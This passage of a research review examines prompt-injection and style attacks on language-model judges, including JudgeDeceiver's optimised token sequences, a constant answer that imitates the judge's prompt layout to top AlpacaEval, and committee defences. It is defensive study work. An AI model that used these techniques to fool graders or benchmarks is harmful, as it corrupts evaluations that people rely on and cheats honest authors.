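The attack phrases transferred almost completely to other models on continuity, but poorly on summaries. On overall summary quality, the phrase that took Flan-T5-xl's average rank to 1.03 worsened it with both Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Shorter phrases sometimes transferred better. On overall reply quality, three words gave an average rank of 2.28 with GPT-3.5, but adding a fourth removed the benefit. The researchers suggest that longer phrases fit the quirks of the model used for the search.

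According to the paper's introduction, the transferred phrases make Llama-2, Mistral and ChatGPT return the maximum score whatever the text. The detailed results support this only for GPT-3.5 on continuity, where a single word raised the mean grade from 3.02 to 4.85 out of 5. On the same quality, Mistral-7B's mean grade rose from 2.01 to 3.27, which was enough to win nearly every ranking but well short of the maximum.

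The researchers tested comparison less thoroughly than absolute scoring. When they transferred the comparison phrases to other models, the effect was mild at best, which is unsurprising because the phrases had only a mild effect on the model they came from. They ran a direct search against Llama-2-7B for absolute scoring but not for comparison, and they did not test GPT-3.5 on comparison because of the cost. The large advantage of comparison under direct attack was therefore shown on only one model, which has 3 billion parameters. Comparison offered less benefit against an attacker who could only transfer phrases, at least on summaries, where absolute scoring with Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 already resisted the attack.

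### Why comparison held up

Raina and colleagues offered an explanation based on swapping the order of the texts. When a judge compares two texts in both orders, it answers "A" each time it prefers the one in first position. An attacker's phrase therefore has to make "A" more likely when it appears in the first text and less likely when it appears in the second. The attacker seems to need one phrase to have two opposite effects.

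This obstacle affects only some phrases. If a phrase makes the judge more likely to answer "A" wherever it appears, it acts like position bias, and averaging the two orders cancels its effect. A phrase that makes the text containing it look better still helps that text after averaging, because it works in either position.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers removed the swap. They searched for new phrases with the attacked text always in the first position, then did the same with the second position. Robustness fell only slightly. A one-word phrase reached an average rank of 6.17 in the first position, compared with 7.48 when the judge used both orders, and a four-word phrase reached 7.06 in the second position, compared with 7.96. If opposed goals had been the main obstacle, these searches should have come much closer to the success they had against absolute scoring, so Raina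 and colleagues concluded that some other feature of comparison probably accounts for much of its robustness.

This negative result is in an appendix, and some later readers have not taken it into account. In their 2026 survey, Al Masoud and colleagues state that comparison creates "competing adversarial objectives" that one phrase can hardly satisfy, but they don't mention the test that undermined this explanation. An operator who believes this explanation may think that asking in both orders protects a judge from injections, when it mainly corrects position bias.

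The same study's second explanation is that under comparison a phrase has to beat whatever rival text it is compared with, whereas under absolute scoring it has to push the judge towards one fixed target, the top grade. This may well be right, and it fits the ablation, since the rival was present with or without the swap, but the researchers did not test it separately. One test would be to search for a phrase that beats a single fixed rival and see whether finding one is much easier. If it is, comparison protects less when an attacker can guess the competing text, for example because the operator compares every submission with the same published model answer.

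### RobustJudge

Li and colleagues built RobustJudge, a much larger test system. The August 2026 version of their study covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models, on eight tasks that include translation, summarisation, programming, mathematics and factual knowledge. For each item, a dataset supplies a good reference answer, and a language model writes a deliberately poor one, which people check for the intended faults. The attacker modifies the poor answer. The judge then either grades the modified answer from 1 to 10 (absolute scoring) or chooses between it and the reference, shown in both orders (pairwise comparison).

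Eight of the attacks are fixed manipulations, most of which insert commands or imitations of the judge's own output. The other seven use optimisation. The strongest was a fixed attack that combines several types of inserted text. Against four judges on machine translation, it succeeded 94.55% of the time under absolute scoring and 51.06% of the time under pairwise comparison. Li and colleagues conclude that comparison gives "only partial robustness".

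The rates of 94.55% and 51.06% count different events, so the gap between them does not measure how much comparison helps. Under absolute scoring, an attack succeeds if the grade rises by any amount that a change in the text's quality does not explain. Under comparison, it succeeds only if the judge fails to choose the good reference over a deliberately poor answer. Suppose a poor translation gets a 2, the reference gets a 9, and an injection raises the 2 to a 4. The attack counts as a success under absolute scoring. If the judge then compares the two translations and still prefers the reference, the attack counts as a failure under comparison, even though both protocols ranked the texts correctly.

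The rate for absolute scoring also includes attacks that lower the quality of the text without changing its grade. These attacks may be common, because Li and colleagues measure a translation's quality by its similarity to the reference, and adding an injection will often reduce that similarity.

Results for individual judges show that the success rate is a poor guide to how much an attack raises grades. Across seven attacks, GPT-5 had a mean success rate of 82.82%, one of the higher figures Li and colleagues mention, but the mean unexplained rise in its grades was only 0.118 of the scale, or about 1.2 points out of 10. The open model gpt-oss-120B had a somewhat higher success rate, 92.10%, but its grades rose by more than twice as much. An operator who cares whether bad work passes would learn more from the size of the rise than from the success rate.

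The 51.06% rate for pairwise comparison lacks a baseline. It includes failures that would have happened without any injection, so the injection may have caused much less than 51.06%.

A fair comparison would measure how often the poor answer beats the reference under each protocol, with and without the injection. In absolute scoring, the judge would grade the two answers separately, and the poor answer would win if it got the higher grade. In pairwise comparison, the judge would see both answers together and choose one. RobustJudge contains all the texts needed for this experiment.

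### Prompts, tasks and additional candidates

Even within pairwise comparison, the attack's success rate depends heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. Li and colleagues ran translation comparisons with three widely used prompt templates and four open judges. The combined attack's success rate ranged from 0.42% to 87.08%, a spread about twice as wide as the gap between the two protocols. Llama-3.1-8B failed 2.50% of the time with one template and 55.00% with another. The very low rates also show that clean failures, where the judge doesn't choose the reference even without an attack, are rare in some configurations.

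The researchers then adjusted one template piece by piece to make it more robust. The final template asks the judge to write its own translation before looking at the candidates. Averaged over three attacks, it cut Mistral-7B's failure rate from 61.67% to 17.50%. For OpenChat-3.5, the model they used while adjusting the template, the rate rose from 2.08% to 6.11%. A prompt that makes one judge more robust may therefore make another slightly less robust, even though the average failure rate fell.

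The failure rate of comparison also varied by task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, comparison failed on 74.0% of code summaries and 69.6% of text summaries, but on only 35.3% of translations and about 30% of items in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Raina and colleagues had found comparison robust on summaries, but their attacks added short phrases with no command in them, whereas the strong attacks in RobustJudge address the judge directly. The missing baseline may also play a part, since even without an attack a judge is more likely to prefer a poor summary than a wrong answer to a maths problem.

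Li and colleagues also varied the number of candidates from two to ten, using one judge, OpenChat-3.5, on text and code summaries. They counted how often the judge put the attacked answer first. The rate fell most sharply when they added a third candidate and generally stayed lower with larger sets. A judge choosing at random would show the same pattern. Its chance of picking the attacked answer would be 50% with two candidates, 33% with three and 10% with ten, with the largest single drop at the third. To show that extra candidates protect the judge, the experimenters would have to compare each rate with the rate for the same answer without an injection.

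The combined attack was the most effective elsewhere, but in this setting an attack that imitates the judge's reasoning did better. Testing a protocol only against the attack that did best elsewhere could therefore make the protocol seem safer than it is.

### Evidence that comparison amplifies style

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured the same event under both protocols and reached the opposite conclusion to Raina and colleagues. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers by six models, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style without changing its factual claims, even false ones. They counted a flip when the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. For absolute scoring, the judge graded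 each answer separately from 1 to 7, and they took its preference from the two grades.

| Judge | Flips, absolute scoring | Flips, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Pairwise preferences flipped about 35% of the time and absolute scores about 9%. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the large models did no better than the small ones. The judges compared each pair in both orders, so position bias does not explain the result.

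These rewrites are the mildest type of injection, and some of them may have been real improvements. MT-Bench answers are open-ended, so nobody can prove that a more confident version isn't better. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 400 prompts that ask for a format a program can check, such as three paragraphs with certain keywords. They told the judges to consider only the format, and gave them pairs in which both answers complied but one was written more persuasively.

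The correct verdict was a tie, and absolute scoring gave the two answers identical grades in 85% to 93% of cases. In pairwise comparison, the judges could choose "tie" but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases. When a judge picks between two texts that are equally good on the stated criterion, style is one of the few differences that can decide the choice. Assertiveness swayed larger judges most easily, while smaller ones often favoured elaborate language.

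Coarse grades probably account for part of this robustness. If a judge gives most decent answers a 6, a small change in style won't change the score, but neither will a small change in quality. An operator who needs a full ranking then has to break many ties some other way. If half the answers share a grade, the tie-breaking method may matter more than the judge's resistance to style.

Still, coarseness cannot explain everything. Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer followed the format instructions and the other broke one, two or three of them but was made more assertive. With Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as judges, absolute scoring remained about as accurate as before. Pairwise comparison became much less accurate when the faulty answer broke one or two instructions, and the drop was smaller when it broke all three. The answers in these pairs differed in quality,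 and absolute scoring detected the difference despite the assertive tone.

The effect was large enough to change a ranking of models. The researchers rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more assertive and recalculated the ranking. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B climbed considerably under pairwise comparison, while the models at the bottom moved less under absolute scoring.

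### Misleading answers and ordinary ones

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found a similar weakness but also a reason to keep using comparison. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but departs from it, for instance by listing many examples of a concept when the instruction asks for one. They also used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice.

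| Judge | Misleading pairs, absolute scoring | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, absolute scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.35% | 36.05% | 51.55% | 60.65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 61.72% | 67.20% |
| GPT-4 | 82.76% | 77.74% | 54.64% | 67.90% |
| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 52.29% | 69.41% |

On misleading pairs, absolute scoring was more accurate with every judge in the table. GPT-3.5-turbo usually picked the impressive answer when it compared the two, which made it less accurate than a coin toss. Absolute scoring's advantage did not come from coarse grades, because the researchers used expected grades here, which almost never tie. For GPT-4o, the gap was only about two percentage points, or six pairs out of 319. Stronger judges may largely overcome this weakness in pairwise comparison, although Tripathi and colleagues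 saw no such improvement in larger open models.

On ordinary pairs, pairwise comparison agreed with human choices clearly more often than absolute scoring did. Some of this difference may come from the whole-number grades in that test, which produce ties where humans had a preference. Jeong and colleagues checked this on 358 further pairs with expected grades and no ties. Comparison still agreed with the human choice more often, by about 4 to 12 percentage points depending on the judge. An operator who switches to absolute scoring to resist superficial appeal therefore loses accuracy on honest submissions, which are the large majority in most settings.

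To see how comparison goes wrong, the researchers also asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before deciding, and read 100 of the explanations that led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer but chose it anyway, giving the fault too little weight when the other answer looked plainer.

This led to a hybrid called PrePair, in which the judge first analyses each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other, and then receives both answers and both analyses and chooses between them. On misleading pairs, PrePair raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.03% to 78.06% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 36.05% to 54.23%, but GPT-4o's by less than half a point. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell by about three points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini but did not fall for GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo. When the judge wrote both analyses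 in one call while seeing both answers, GPT-4o-mini reached only 68.65%, so most of its gain came from reading each answer alone.

PrePair might not help against an injected command. Its separate analysis is as exposed to the injection as absolute scoring is, and if the injection steers it, the judge carries a false analysis into the final comparison. Jeong and colleagues tested misleading answers, not commands, so the size of this risk is unknown.

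### Which manipulation, and how large a difference in quality

These studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they tested different manipulations. Raina and colleagues used short phrases found by search, which contained no argument or command. Tripathi and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues used fluent answers in a style that judges favor. Showing the judge a rival text could plausibly weaken the phrases, because a summary that ends in a few stray words has no obvious advantage over a normal one. It could also strengthen the effect of style, because a confident answer looks better beside a cautious one than it would alone. This account fits the results, but none of these studies tested both kinds of manipulation on the same judges and texts.

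The difference in quality between the texts also matters. Comparison resisted assertive style best when the faulty answer broke all three instructions, and a deliberately poor translation beats a reference less easily than one good essay beats another. An exam board that only wants to stop failing work from passing could get useful protection by comparing each essay with a known borderline pass. A competition ranking twenty strong entries would get less protection, because small manipulations can decide close comparisons.

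The evidence is weakest for plain commands, the simplest injections and the ones an ordinary author is most likely to try. Of the experiments above, only RobustJudge tested them under both absolute scoring and pairwise comparison, and it counted success differently in each. Maloyan and Namiot also recommend pairwise comparison, but their main results, as Al Masoud and colleagues summarise them, are broken down by attack, model and task, not by protocol. Maloyan's 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, sorts attacks into direct commands and manipulations of content, and its headline results are broken down in the same way as those of the earlier work.

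### Newer judges

Most of the direct evidence concerns models that operators have since replaced. Flan-T5-xl and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and the judges in the studies of style date from 2024 or earlier. RobustJudge includes GPT-5, but reports GPT-5's results across attacks only for absolute scoring. Yang and colleagues tried their automated style attack under both protocols on judges that include o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1, and report an overall success rate above 65%, so newer models are still vulnerable to such attacks.

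Research on search engines offers a better way to measure attacks on comparison. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) builds on experiments by Qian and colleagues, who had language models choose the most relevant document from a pair, a set or a list. They first ran each choice without an injection, then placed one in a document the model had not chosen. Each successful attack therefore changed a verdict recorded without the injection, which removes the baseline problem in RobustJudge. Their injections worked at either end of a document. The experiments cover only protocols in which the model sees several documents together, so they can't show whether grading each document alone is safer.

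## Attacks built to win pairwise comparisons

Raina and colleagues searched for phrases of at most four words that would win comparisons, but had little success. Later researchers used longer sequences, stronger search methods, or text that imitates the layout of the judge's prompt. Their best attacks won about nine comparisons in ten, and swapping the order of the texts did not stop them.

### JudgeDeceiver

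Shi and colleagues designed JudgeDeceiver to attack judges that pick the best answer from a set. The attacker knows the target question, the judge's prompt and the judge model's parameters, but not the competing answers or how many there are.

The attacker does not know the competing answers, so they have a public model write stand-ins. They then search for a sequence of tokens that, when added to an answer, makes the judge prefer that answer to the stand-ins wherever it appears in the list. The search uses gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the verdict. Computing them requires access to the judge's parameters.

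The first version of the study, from March 2024, used 20-token sequences and two judges, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B. The researchers chose ten questions from MT-Bench and ten from LLMBar. For each question, they compared a poor answer with 50 good answers by ten models, in both orders. The table's first column of figures is the judge's error rate without an injection.

| Judge and questions | Poor answer wins, no injection | Poor answer wins, with injection | Wins in both orders, with injection |
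|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5, MT-Bench | 0.5% | 89.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenChat-3.5, LLMBar | 10.8% | 88.0% | 81.0% |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 10.8% | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| Mistral-7B, LLMBar | 14.3% | 93.2% | 86.6% |

The table implies that under the strict rule, which requires a win in both orders, the honest answer would win between 0.2% and 5% of pairs. Every other pair would be either a win for the attacked answer or a tie. A single sequence can therefore work in both positions, which Raina and colleagues had at first thought would be difficult.

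The strict rule takes only one extra comparison per pair, and it does stop weaker attacks from attackers who have not prepared for it. With a handwritten sentence praising it, an answer won 18.8% of comparisons judged by Mistral-7B on LLMBar, barely more than it won without the sentence, and only 0.2% of pairs in both orders. The researchers also adapted a general method for breaking models' safety training. On MT-Bench, this attack won 38% of comparisons judged by Mistral-7B, but only 8.6% of pairs in both orders.

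Adding candidates also helped only when the attacker had not prepared for that many. On one question with Mistral-7B, sequences prepared for sets of four answers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time with two, three or four candidates, but 79% of the time with five. When the search used sets of five, success stayed at 99% or above, though the search needed more computing power. According to the final version's abstract, the judge picks the attacked answer "no matter what other candidate responses are", which is somewhat too strong given the drop to 79%.

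JudgeDeceiver needs a separate search for every question, so the attacker must have the question in advance. That is realistic for a take-home essay or a public benchmark, but much less so for an exam taken in a hall. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, the final version of the paper reports average success rates of 89% to 99% on four open models. The attacker may not need the real judge's parameters, because sequences optimised on Llama-3-8B also succeeded 88% of the time against Claude-3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. They transferred much better than the short phrases Raina and colleagues tested on summaries.

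### Attacking the verdict and the explanation

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, tested two attacks on 3-billion-parameter judges. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers for which people had chosen a winner and added a sequence to answer B. An attack succeeded if the judge changed its verdict to B.

The first attack targets the verdict by searching for a sequence that makes the judge more likely to output "B" and less likely to output "A". The second also targets the judge's written explanation, using a sequence meant to fill it with praise for answer B and keep criticism out.

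| Text added to answer B | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful sequences with their tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Handwritten instruction or persuasion | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Sequence aimed at the explanation | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Sequence aimed at the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

Adding random, meaningless words changed just over 1% of verdicts, so the content of the optimised sequences accounts for nearly all of their success. The order of the tokens matters too, since shuffled sequences had a low success rate.

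The attack on the explanation changed about half as many verdicts as the direct attack, perhaps because its search had to optimize for several goals at once. It could still cause more trouble for an operator who spot-checks explanations, since a wrong verdict would come with plausible reasons. But Maloyan and colleagues counted only changed verdicts, so their results don't show how often the attack altered the explanation.

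They also never swapped the order of the answers, so some of the 31% to 32% may come from sequences that, like position bias, make the judge reply "B" whatever B contains. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the adapted safety-breaking method lost most of its wins when the attacked answer had to win in both orders.

JudgeDeceiver's success rate of 23% to 24% in this test is far below the roughly 90% in the original study, but the two tests may not have used the same attack. Maloyan and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver as a universal template that needs neither the model's parameters nor a new search for each case, whereas the original attack needs both. Differences in response quality are unlikely to explain the gap, because the original attack overturned verdicts that the judges otherwise got right at least 85% of the time.

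### A constant answer that beats GPT-4

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked judges without access to the judges' parameters. Their main target was AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to a reference model's on 805 instructions. AlpacaEval's *Leaderboard* lists the November 2023 version of GPT-4 as both the reference model and the judge.

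The researchers submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. They could query the judge, GPT-4, but assumed that the test questions were secret. No human would prefer such a constant answer, and the researchers' first attempts, which contained self-praise or instructions to choose them, won less than 1% of comparisons.

A different constant answer won most of the comparisons. It imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that GPT-4 mistook fake text inside the answer for the real question and candidate answers. The researchers wrote this answer by hand, then improved it by random search, making small changes and keeping those that worked better on a few questions from a public dataset.

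| Benchmark | Handwritten answer | With random search | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval adjusts win rates for length to make the benchmark harder to game, because judges tend to favour long answers. The attack's constant answer was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate by almost ten points.

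The first two benchmarks use pairwise comparison, while MT-Bench used absolute scoring in this experiment. The attack matched or beat the best verified model under both protocols. Pairwise comparison therefore gave no obvious protection here, although win rates and grades measure different things.

Swapping the answers did not help either, because the researchers designed the text to win from both positions. It exploited GPT-4's preference for the first answer in one position, and made the reference answer look like a wrong reply to the counterfeit question in the other. If pairwise comparison protects a judge by showing it a genuine answer alongside the attack, an attack that makes the judge misread that answer removes the protection.

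The handwritten answer hardly worked on weaker judges, winning 2.9% of comparisons (adjusted for length) with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B. The researchers suggest that these models are harder to mislead in this way because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. Random search raised the win rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. Letting the search use the actual test questions added only four or five percentage points, so keeping the questions secret barely hindered the attack.

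Hiding the judge's prompt was not a much better defense. Zheng, Pang and colleagues ran the search on reworded versions of the prompt, then tested the resulting constant answer on the official one, with Llama-3-8B as the judge. It won 92.1% of the time.

A benchmark's operator could easily spot a model that gives 805 identical answers, but the same text also works when the attacker attaches it to genuine answers. With Llama-3 judges, the researchers attached it to answers from GPT-3.5 and reached win rates above 90%.

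### Fixed and varied opponents

In benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, the opponent never changes. If x_m is the entrant's answer to question m, r_m is the reference answer and F is the probability that the judge prefers the entrant's answer, averaged over both orders, the win rate is

W = (1/M) Σ F(x_m, r_m)

where M is the number of questions. Since every r_m is fixed, the only thing that can change W is the entrant's own text. The protocol is then close to absolute scoring, with the reference answer serving as part of the instructions.

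A known, fixed opponent also makes the attack easier, because the attacker can practise against the exact text that the submission will face until it wins. Submissions are never compared with each other, so a trick that works against that one opponent is enough to reach the top of the ranking.

The AlpacaEval result does not show how much a fixed opponent helps the attacker. The attacker knew which model would write the reference answers, but could not read them in advance because the questions were secret. The constant answer also worked by confusing the judge about where the opponent's text was, a method that would probably work against many opponents. JudgeDeceiver beat 50 different answers that its search had not used. Varying the opponent probably makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

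An exam board that compares each essay with a borderline pass can at least avoid giving attackers a known essay to practise against. It could keep a pool of borderline essays secret and draw several at random for each submission. If it drew only one, the result would depend on luck, because some borderline essays are easier to beat than others.

AlpacaEval's immediate response was to disclose the attack. In a GitHub thread from October 2024, xszheng2020 (2024), who had submitted the constant answer, agreed to the maintainer's request to rename the entry "NullModel (adversarial)" and publish its output so that people could find it. These changes warned leaderboard readers but did not make the judge harder to fool. The project's documentation, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, says that the benchmark should not replace human evaluation in high-stakes decisions.

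Arena-Hard-Auto changed more. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 as judges, and can control for style features such as length and formatting. It still uses a fixed opponent, at least in the version added to NeMo Skills, a toolkit for running benchmarks. That version uses o3-mini in place of the original baseline, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* gives as GPT-4-0314. Changing the opponent makes attacks practised against the old one less useful, but an attacker can practise against the new one. Controlling for style does not address fake prompt layouts.

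### Effects on a ranking

When a judge compares every text with every other, an injection in one text also affects the results of honest authors. Suppose a judge ranks five essays, from A (the best) to E (the worst), by number of wins, and without an injection the better essay always wins. The table shows each essay's number of wins in four cases.

| Essay | No injection | E injects and beats everyone | E injects but beats only A and C | D and E inject |
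|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| E | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 or 3 |

If E beats everyone, it takes first place and each honest essay loses one win and one place. The order A, B, C, D stays the same because all four lose the same amount. Real judges' preferences are less clear-cut, so two honest essays could be nearly tied and separated only by their results against E, a difference the injection would erase.

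An injection that wins only some comparisons can do more damage to the honest order than one that wins them all. If E beats only A and C, then A no longer ranks above B, and C no longer ranks above D. The results also contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats E and E beats A. An operator could investigate cycles, though honest judges also produce them when texts are close in quality. If E beats every other text, there is no cycle, and the results look the same as if E were an excellent essay.

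When both D and E inject, the two worst essays take the top two places. The honest essays keep their order, but A falls to third, B to fourth and C to fifth, so if the top two win a prize, no honest author gets one. The winner between D and E depends on how the two injections interact, which none of the studies above tested. One may overpower the other, or they may cancel out and leave the judge to decide on quality. If the judge picks whichever essay is shown first, averaging the two orders gives each half a win, and they tie at 3.5.

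More generally, if k authors have injections that beat every honest text, they take the first k places. Under absolute scoring, the same authors might all tie with top marks, while everyone else would keep their grades and lose only places. Honest authors also keep their win rates if each text is compared with a fixed opponent, because those rates depend only on their own texts and that opponent. But if every text is compared with every other, A's share of wins drops from 100% to 75% with one injected text and to 50% with two, so honest authors get lower grades if the operator converts wins into grades.

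Real injections do not win every time, but even a moderate success rate can raise a text's rank substantially. Suppose the worst essay in a class of thirty contains an injection that works equally often against every rival. At a success rate of 90%, similar to JudgeDeceiver's, the essay would win about 26 of its 29 comparisons and finish third or fourth. At 31%, the rate of the verdict attack on Qwen2.5-3B, it would win nine and finish around 21st, well short of a prize but possibly high enough to pass.

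### Stronger and more recent judges

Most of these results come from judges that are small, old or both. Maloyan and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters, and the first version of JudgeDeceiver used models with about 7 billion. The strongest judges tested against either JudgeDeceiver or the constant answer were versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3, which developers have since replaced several times.

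Tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence on whether stronger judges are safer. According to Al Masoud and colleagues' summary of the later study by Maloyan and Namiot, attacks succeeded on average 50% to 68% of the time against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus. These averages are not specific to pairwise comparison, and the two stronger judges were already old when the study appeared. The constant answer showed the opposite pattern before the random search. The handwritten version fooled GPT-4, but both Llama-3 models largely ignored it. Strong models may be better at resisting crude commands but easier to mislead with a convincing imitation of their own instructions.

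Hwang and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models were not much better at resisting persuasive language in wrong maths solutions, and that pairwise comparison was also susceptible. Telling the judge to guard against persuasion did not remove the effect. Persuasive language is a milder manipulation than JudgeDeceiver, but any author can write it without running a search or having access to a model.

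Another 2025 study, by Zhao and colleagues, tested judges that check answers to problems during the training of other models. Al Masoud and colleagues report that judges including GPT-4o and Claude-4 accepted answers with almost no content as correct, in the worst cases about 80% of the time or more. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves instead of examining the answer, and larger models did this more. A judge can therefore be good at solving problems and still be easy to fool about someone else's solution. These judges were not choosing between rival texts, so the result does not show how pairwise comparison would fare.

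The closest evidence on newer judges in pairwise comparison is still the automated style attack by Yang and colleagues, which succeeded without imitating the judge's prompt. Arena-Hard-Auto, with its newer judges, would be a natural place to retest counterfeit layouts, since it still uses pairwise comparison and the original attack on it is public.

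## Experiments on committees of judges

Researchers first proposed committees of judges to save money and improve accuracy, and later tested them against injections. The main security result comes from Maloyan and Namiot, whose attacks succeeded 25% to 74% of the time against single judges but only 10% to 19% against a mixed committee of seven. Voting alone does not easily explain so large a drop, and no independent replication is known.

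### Committees for accuracy and cost

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed the Panel of LLM Evaluators, which RoPoLL later modified, in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They wanted an alternative to the usual judge at the time, GPT-4, because it was expensive and tended to favour answers from its own model family. Their panel had three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). It used a majority vote to decide whether an answer was correct, and averaged the judges' scores when they rated answers from 1 to 5.

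The table shows how well the judges agreed with human graders on three sets of factual questions, as measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

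The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less to run. However, it beat its own best member by at most 0.014, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than that member. Most of its advantage over GPT-4 therefore came from the small models being better at this task, not from the vote. GPT-4's prompt also explains part of the gap, since telling the model not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. The panel is still useful in practice because an operator may not know in advance which small model will do best.

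The panel also reduced favouritism. On one set of questions, each judge overrated its own model more than it overrated any other. Voting dilutes this kind of error because Haiku would not be expected to share GPT-3.5's bias toward its own answers. An injection, by contrast, can push every judge in the same direction. Verga and colleagues did not test attacks, and because they averaged the judges' scores, a single steered judge could move a 1-to-5 score by up to 1.33 points.

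Later studies found smaller gains in accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge did at least as well as the full panel in every condition. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that taking five votes instead of one from the small model Qwen3-1.7B raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### The experiment by Maloyan and Namiot

Maloyan and Namiot tested five single judges on four tasks: predicting which answer people prefer, assessing answers to search queries, comparing chatbot answers from MT-Bench, and reviewing code. They used 50 items per task, so each attack's success rate against a judge is based on 200 attempts. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a grade by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

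The first and simplest attack was a plain command. The second put a run of long, rare words before the command, and the third disguised the command as part of the evaluation. The fourth, an adaptive search, repeatedly altered the injected text and kept the versions that worked best on the judge. According to Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, each search could call the judge 1,000 times.

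| Judge or committee | Plain command | Rare words | Disguised command | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Three models, same architecture | 38.5% | 32.7% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
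| Three models, mixed | 29.3% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Five models, mixed | 18.7% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| Seven models, mixed | 12.4% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 19.3% |

The attacks' success also depended on the task. The plain command worked 63.4% of the time when judges predicted human preferences but 38.9% of the time in code review. The paper does not break down the committee results by task, so it is unclear whether committees help equally on both tasks.

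The paper gives margins of error of about two to four points for the committees, but the thesis widens them to 5.5–6.8 points for the adaptive search, which is about what 200 attempts would produce. With these wider margins, chance could account for the difference between five judges and seven.

The size of the improvement depends on which single judge the committee replaces. The thesis reports a reduction of 47 to 55 points for committees of five to seven, measured against Gemma-3-4B, the most vulnerable judge. But an operator who could afford a committee containing Claude-3-Opus could also use Claude-3-Opus alone. The mixed committee of three beat Claude-3-Opus by only 0.5 to 3.5 points, depending on the attack, well within the margin of error. The committee of five beat it by 10 to 16 points and the committee of seven by 15 to 24.

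### Comparing the committees with the single judges

The paper does not state which models made up each committee. If the committee of five consisted of the five judges in the table, and the adaptive search steered each one independently at its own rate, the voting formula, adjusted for unequal rates, predicts that the attack would win a majority about 66% of the time. The reported rate is 26.8%.

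Correlated errors do not explain this gap. If the judges' failures overlapped as much as their different rates allowed, the committee would still fail 58.2% of the time, the median of the five rates.

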